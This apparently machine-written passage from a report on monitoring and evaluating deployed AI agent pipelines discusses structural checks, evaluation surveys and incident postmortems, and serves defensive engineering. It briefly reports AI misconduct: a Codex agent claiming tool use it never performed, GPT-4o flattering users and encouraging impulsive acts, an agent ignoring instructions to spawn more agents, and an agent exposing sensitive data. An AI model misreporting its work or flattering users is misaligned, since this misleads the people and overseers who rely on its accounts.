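A language model also filters the tool's results, which makes them less repeatable. The static search gave the same 340 candidates in each of three trials, but the filter kept only 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. A team that can inspect more false alarms could read the unfiltered list.

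A bounded loop can still waste money. A limit of fifty would not have stopped the refund run that fetched the same order record forty times. Hou and colleagues leave out loops that can be recognized as making no progress only by reading the model's output, and finding those requires a trace.

| Tool | Tested on | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentproof | 18 workflows written for the test | Structural defects in 5; no approval step in 10 | None for structure; one for approval, with other cases debatable |
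| APSIS | 135 faulty and 135 repaired workflows | About 113 | About 11 |
| APSIS | More than 40 open-source projects | 36 | Not reported |
| Loop detector | 6,549 repositories | 68 | 6 |

### A policy file that no stage passes on

The missing policy file is at the limit of what static analysis can detect. Agentproof checks the order of the stages, which is correct, so it finds nothing wrong. APSIS also checks how data passes between stages, and it reports an input as missing if the stage requires it, only a connection can supply it, and no connection does.

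This works only if the framework or developer marks the policy file as required. If the harness treats the file as optional and supplies an empty text by default, APSIS will not report it as missing. The connection may also exist but deliver nothing, for example because a colleague has renamed the file. The graph is then correct, and only a check of the text that arrives can detect the fault.

| Fault | Stage order | Data connections | Text received during a run |
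|---|---|---|---|
| No connection carries the required file | Missed | Found | Found |
| No connection carries the file, but empty text is the default | Missed | Missed | Found |
| The connection exists, but the file has a new name | Missed | Missed | Found |
| The file arrives with a typo that allows refunds for the whole order | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the check compares it with an approved copy |

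### Checks on a live pipeline

The simplest structural check during operation is to compare the items that went through the pipeline with a manifest, the list of expected items. Boston and colleagues' structural monitor compared only the number of documents, and even that requires a correct definition of a document.

Comparing identifiers is safer than comparing totals. Suppose the shop processes ten refund requests overnight, but the pipeline loses request 7 and handles request 3 twice. The totals agree at ten, but a list of identifiers shows that one customer received nothing and another may have received two refunds. The shop should compare identifiers after each stage, since a single check at the end wouldn't show where request 7 disappeared. It should also record rejected requests, or the check will report them as lost.

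The same method can work within one request. Rehman and colleagues describe a system in which several agents worked in parallel and some of their contributions were missing from the final result. If the harness is configured to require contributions from three agents, it can stop when only two have contributed.

A handoff check validates the data that one stage passes to the next. In one CrewAI report, a model tried to ask another agent a question but left out the agent's name. The harness passed on the empty name, and the user saw an obscure Python error. In another report, a manager agent sent structured data to a tool that accepted only plain text. Checking the required fields and their types before the call would catch both problems, and the harness could then return an error message showing the model what to correct.

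Chen, Chen and colleagues link 62 bugs to changes that developers accepted in the harness. Unexpected tool arguments were involved in 22 of these bugs, and the fixes commonly checked the arguments before running the tool.

For the refund pipeline, a few rules would cover the main handoffs:

| Handoff | What the harness checks |
|---|---|
| Look up to Check policy | The order number matches the one in the customer's message |
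| Policy file to Check policy | The text isn't empty and is identical to the approved version |
| Check policy to Refund | The identity check succeeded, and the amount is no higher than the price paid |
| Refund to Reply | The payment service confirmed the same amount |

Only some of these rules are about format. A type check alone would accept 50471 in place of 50417, because both are valid order numbers.

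Live checks are also necessary when a pipeline changes its own structure. Some frameworks let agents add agents or connections during a run. After such a change, the graph that the team checked before release no longer describes the pipeline. Xavier and colleagues recommend either checking the graph again after each change or not allowing changes.

### Changing the architecture

Comparing architectures can show how a structural choice affects errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues' bug reports show how different harnesses handled tool calls in which the model gave unexpected arguments. In LangChain, 11 of the 12 reported cases ended in a crash. In Gemini CLI, which often returns the error to the model and lets it try again, 13 of 29 became retry loops. CrewAI displayed the error as output in 5 of 7 cases. The projects also have different users and models, so the harness may not explain all of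 the difference.

Experiments can keep more of these conditions the same. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared five architectures:

- a single agent
- several agents that work independently
- a centralized team, in which one agent coordinates the others
- a decentralized team, whose members exchange messages directly
- a hybrid with both a coordinator and direct messages

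The first version of the study covered 180 combinations of architecture, model and benchmark, with the same tools and matched token budgets. Otherwise, a team of agents might do better merely because it used more tokens. Matching the budgets also makes a drawback of coordination visible, because tokens that agents use to message each other are no longer available for the task.

The best architecture depended on the task. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a centralized team scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Coordination overhead hurt performance most on tasks with many tools, and teams brought little or no benefit once a single agent scored above about 45%.

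The study also reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams, where the coordinator can catch mistakes. The larger figure can't mean that whole tasks failed 17 times as often as with a single agent, because if a single agent fails even 10% of its tasks, a team that fails all of them has only ten times as many failures.

The researchers later revised their analysis, and not every effect in the first version still has statistical support. A team should treat the amplification factors and the 45% threshold as descriptions of those experiments, not as design rules. It can run the same comparison on its own tasks, with equal budgets. The refund pipeline is a chain of dependent steps, so dividing it among more agents would probably add messages and cost without making refunds more accurate.

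Comparing architectures at matched budgets doesn't isolate the effect of a single connection, because the architectures differ in several ways at once. The experiment by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues is more useful for that purpose because it added one direct route for evidence.

### Faults in what the model writes

A pipeline can pass every structural check and still produce wrong results. Suppose all the stages connect, the right policy file arrives, and the identity check succeeds before payment, but the model misreads the policy and approves $60 for the broken kettle. The amount is a number no higher than the price paid for the order, and the payment service confirms it. Finding this error requires the correct answer for comparison, a rule about the price of the damaged item, or a judge that reads the policy.

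A model can also ignore instructions that the pipeline delivers correctly. In one Codex bug, the harness started a second agent and sent it a message explaining its task. The message arrived intact, but the agent ignored it, copied the behaviour of the agent that had started it, and tried to start more agents. Chen, Chen and colleagues found 67 bugs in which a model had ignored its instructions, and 54 of them gave no visible sign of failure.

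Fabricated statements are just as hard to see in a graph of the permitted steps. In another report, Codex said it had opened a browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic, but the user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. An evaluator can catch such a claim by comparing it with the tool calls in the trace.

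## How deployed agents are evaluated and how failures come to light

Companies that run agents rely mainly on people to check the agents' work, and several well-documented failures became known through user complaints instead of monitoring. The evidence comes from surveys, interviews and the postmortems that operators publish after incidents.

### What teams say they do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews, conducted between April and November 2025, with the teams behind 20 agent systems. It also reports a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on systems in production or a pilot phase. Only 31 of the 86 answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one method.

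| Method | Share of teams | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| People check the output | 74% | 57% to 86% |
| LLM judge | 52% | 35% to 68% |
| Rules | 42% | 26% to 59% |

There are too few answers to be sure that judges are more common than rules. The sample may also be unusual, because many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks and from events for agent developers. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

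Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with expected outputs). Teams in regulated fields said no public data existed, and some spent months collecting and labelling their own. Others configure the agent differently for each client, so one test set would not suit every client. These are good reasons for not having a shared benchmark, but they don't prevent a team from building its own. Four of the five teams with a benchmark had built it from sources like old test cases, logs and support tickets. The refund shop could do the same with past requests and the amounts its clerks approved.

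A larger survey found that more teams record runs than evaluate them. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, which collected 1,340 responses in late 2025, 89% of organisations could observe their agents, but only 52% tested them on a fixed set of tasks and 37% evaluated them in live use. Among those with agents in production, 23% did no evaluation. LangChain sells software for tracing and evaluation, so its respondents probably use such tools more than most companies do. Other vendors have a similar interest in the results. Monte Carlo, for example, sells monitoring software, and *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026) reports in its headline that two thirds of organisations ship agents before they are ready to support them.

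Teams that do evaluate often distrust the results or can't use them. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark based on companies' own tasks, includes a survey of 27 companies with AI products, of which 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their product and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, and 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One team measured how well its product's answers were grounded in customers' documents, but had no plan for a score of 0.5 except to "monitor for trends".

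Low scores were usually hard to diagnose because they could come from the prompt, the document search, the model or its settings. One participant avoided this problem by linking every test to a written requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product didn't meet. In the refund pipeline, an engineer can work out what to repair from the message "the policy stage received an empty file", but not from an overall score of 4.6 out of ten.

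### Judges that choose cases for experts

All the interviewed teams that used LLM judges also had people review the output. In two cases, one in insurance and one in cloud engineering, a judge gives each response a confidence score. Responses with low scores go to experts, who also check a random share of the rest. Similarly, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) recommends comparing two versions of an agent by using judges to decide where to audit and trusted labels to decide which version is better.

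The random share is necessary because a judge's confident verdicts can be wrong. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a week. The judge sends 100 doubtful ones to a clerk, who also checks 45 of the other 900 at random. If nine of those 900 are wrong, the clerk has only a 37% chance of seeing any of them that week. After three months, the clerk will have checked 585 confident verdicts and found about six errors, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. The sample measures how often the judge misses errors, but most of those errors still reach customers.

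Human review also has weaknesses. In many of the systems Pan and colleagues studied, the agent proposes an action and a person approves it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of agent use in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that reviewers can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see clearly what it did and have real control over it. They also warn that reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because reviewers become complacent. A clerk who has approved 199 correct refunds in a row may not read the 200th carefully. The shop can measure this by adding a few requests with known errors to the clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk catches.

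### A/B tests and late feedback

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the old or new version of an agent and compares the results. Teams without a benchmark often use this method because it doesn't require a set of known correct answers, only a measure such as the share of refunds that clerks later reverse. Because assignment is random, a busy holiday week affects both versions equally.

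These tests can take a long time. If clerks reverse 2% of refunds under the old version, the shop needs about 3,800 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. With 1,000 requests a week split evenly, that takes almost eight weeks.

Feedback can also arrive long after the run. Pan and colleagues describe insurance agents whose mistakes become known only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. In the shop, a customer may not notice a missing refund until the next bank statement. Suppose the old and new versions of the agent both make errors in 2% of refunds, and half of those errors are discovered within two weeks. If the shop evaluates the new version two weeks after its last run, its error rate will appear to be about 1%, compared with 2% in the old version's complete record. An A/B test avoids this false difference if both groups run over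 the same weeks, but the shop still has to wait for late complaints to measure the full error rate.

An A/B test can't reveal a fault that both versions share. It can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. If the new version skips the identity check, customers receive their money sooner and give better ratings, so the shop might adopt it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small A/B test indicated that users liked the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the evaluations and the A/B test. The rollout began on 24 April 2025, the problem was clear by the 27th, and OpenAI started to restore the old version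 on the 28th.

The A/B test compared the right versions, but it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and usage patterns, which were the wrong measures for detecting sycophancy. The update's training had also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so the test partly measured what the training had optimized. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation before release measured it. A judge comparing the two versions for sycophancy might have revealed the change.

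### Three faults at once in a model service

In August and September 2025, three faults worsened some responses from Anthropic's Claude models. The table draws on Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, except for the last column, which applies the scopes of monitoring to each fault.

| Fault | Active | Check that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | From 5 August; fix deployed on 4 September, with the rollout still under way in mid-September | Structural: a rule that compares each request's type with the server's |
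| Servers sometimes produced out-of-place text, such as Thai words in an English answer | 25 August to 2 September | Within-run: a rule for unexpected characters |
| A compiler error sometimes removed the most probable next token | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back between 4 and 12 September | Cross-run: a comparison with the same calculation on other hardware |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation and began investigating only late in the month. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

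The first fault was also too rare to show up in a benchmark score. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If Anthropic had sent 500 test tasks with one request each to the live service, about four would have reached the wrong servers. Even if this had made all four fail, the score would have dropped by only 0.8 points, which is within the usual variation between identical runs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault much worse, and at its peak two days later it affected 16% of that model's requests.

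A rule that checked the length of each request against the type of server handling it could have flagged the first misrouted request. Engineers would not have needed to read conversations, which Anthropic's privacy controls restrict. Comparing users would also have helped, because once a user's request was misrouted, their later messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some people therefore received many poor answers while others noticed nothing.

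The compiler error was harder to find. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The error then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran beforehand, so a single comparison could easily have missed it. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

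### Three changes to a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar period in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes to the product around the model.

The first was a deliberate choice by Anthropic, which lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March because some users faced very long waits. Its tests had shown slightly worse results with much less delay, but the company misjudged how users would weigh quality against speed. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

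The second was a bug. From 26 March, the harness was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had made earlier decisions. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

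Checking the structure of the model's input could have caught this bug on the second turn after a break, when the reasoning from the first turn was missing. Monitoring efficiency might also have caught it. Each deletion changed the prompt, so the provider could no longer reuse the cached copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Comparing cache reads in resumed sessions before and after the release would probably have shown a sharp drop.

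The third change, on 16 April, added a prompt instruction for Claude to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had found no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic reversed the change on 20 April. If the drop was three percentage points on a benchmark of 500 tasks, about four runs per version would usually detect it. More runs of the original evaluations might not have helped, because they may not have covered the kind of task on which Claude did worse.

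Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, found signs of the decline by comparing runs across 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). She found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it towards editing it straight away. Any team with stored traces can track this process measure without needing correct answers. The postmortem doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms she found match those it describes.

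Postmortems, like bug reports, cover only faults that somebody noticed, and companies choose whether to publish them. Identifying a check that would have caught a fault is also easier once the fault is known, and the postmortems don't show how many false alarms such checks would have raised.

Smaller operators can't rely on complaints as much. If a shop mishandles 10 of its 200 weekly requests and one in 50 affected customers complains, it will receive roughly one complaint every five weeks.

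### When to check during a run

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI in September 2025, proposes three factors for deciding how much live checking an agent needs. They are the stakes of its actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and the agent's affordances, such as persistent memory or the freedom to choose its own tools. More freedom calls for more checks because failures can build up over several steps. The framework counts access to personal data as high-stakes and treats payments and sent messages as irreversible.

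Applied to the refund pipeline, these factors lead to different timings for different stages:

| Stage | Reason | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | A wrong label does little harm if a later stage corrects it | Afterwards, on a sample |
| Look up | Opening the wrong customer's record exposes personal data | Before the lookup |
| Refund | The shop may not get the money back | Before the payment |
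| Reply | The shop can't recall an email | Amount before sending, tone afterwards |

Whether to check refunds before or after payment depends partly on how easily the shop can recover wrong payments. Suppose one refund in 100 pays $48 to the wrong person, and a check catches 90% of these errors but also flags 5% of correct refunds. A clerk reviews the same flagged cases whether the check runs before or after payment. If wrong payments can't be recovered, checking first saves about 43 cents per request. It also delays some honest customers, which costs about 10 cents per request if each delay costs the shop $2 in goodwill, so checking first is worthwhile. If the shop could recover nine of ten wrong payments the next day, checking first would save only about 4 cents per request, and checking after payment would be better.

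Live checks also require computation. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends monitoring high-stakes agents most heavily. Its example is Anthropic's filters for model outputs, which at first added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flags. The drawback is that the heavier check can't catch violations that the light one misses. If the light check catches 80% of violations and the heavier one confirms 90% of those, the system stops only 72%.

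Srikumar and Nguyen also point to network security, where companies may log one data packet in 1,000. Sampling works for estimating how often a common fault occurs, but it would almost certainly miss a single serious event, so actions that can do serious damage need a check every time. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

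Another approach is to limit what an agent can do, so that it needs less monitoring. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do this. Six allow their agents only to read data, and three run them in an isolated test environment. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that limits work only for failures that someone can predict, and that monitoring is for the rest. This is only partly right, because monitoring rules also depend on someone predicting the failure. Limits also reduce the damage from unexpected failures, since an agent that can't make payments can't make a wrong one.

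### What teams leave out

Quality receives the most attention because human reviewers mainly judge whether outputs are correct. Suitability is harder to judge from the output alone. Pan and colleagues suggest that rule-based checks are less common because work such as customer support requires expert judgment that they can't capture. Such checks can still verify the order of the steps and the amount paid, though not the wording of an email.

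Interviewed teams pay less attention to efficiency. They told Pan and colleagues that model costs are negligible beside the wages of the experts the agents assist, and two thirds of the surveyed systems can take minutes or longer to respond. That justifies using an expensive model, but token counts are still worth tracking because they can reveal a defect, as the lost cache in Claude Code shows. Only 39% of respondents compared their agent with the software or human work it replaced, so many teams may not know whether it saves time overall.

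Boston and colleagues describe standard practice as tracking average performance and raising an alert when it crosses a threshold. This would miss a routing fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Neither LangChain nor Pan and colleagues report structural checks as a separate category, so it is unknown how many teams make them. Some teams may lack the data for these checks. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI reports that current agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. Teams can add the most important records themselves, for example by logging the length and version of every file a stage receives.

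Teams also have little evidence for choosing between more elaborate monitors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry sources, found only nine sources that had evaluated their methods in live production. Most of the others used stored data or controlled settings, or only described their methods. A team can therefore start with a few rules for its most serious errors without passing over a proven alternative.
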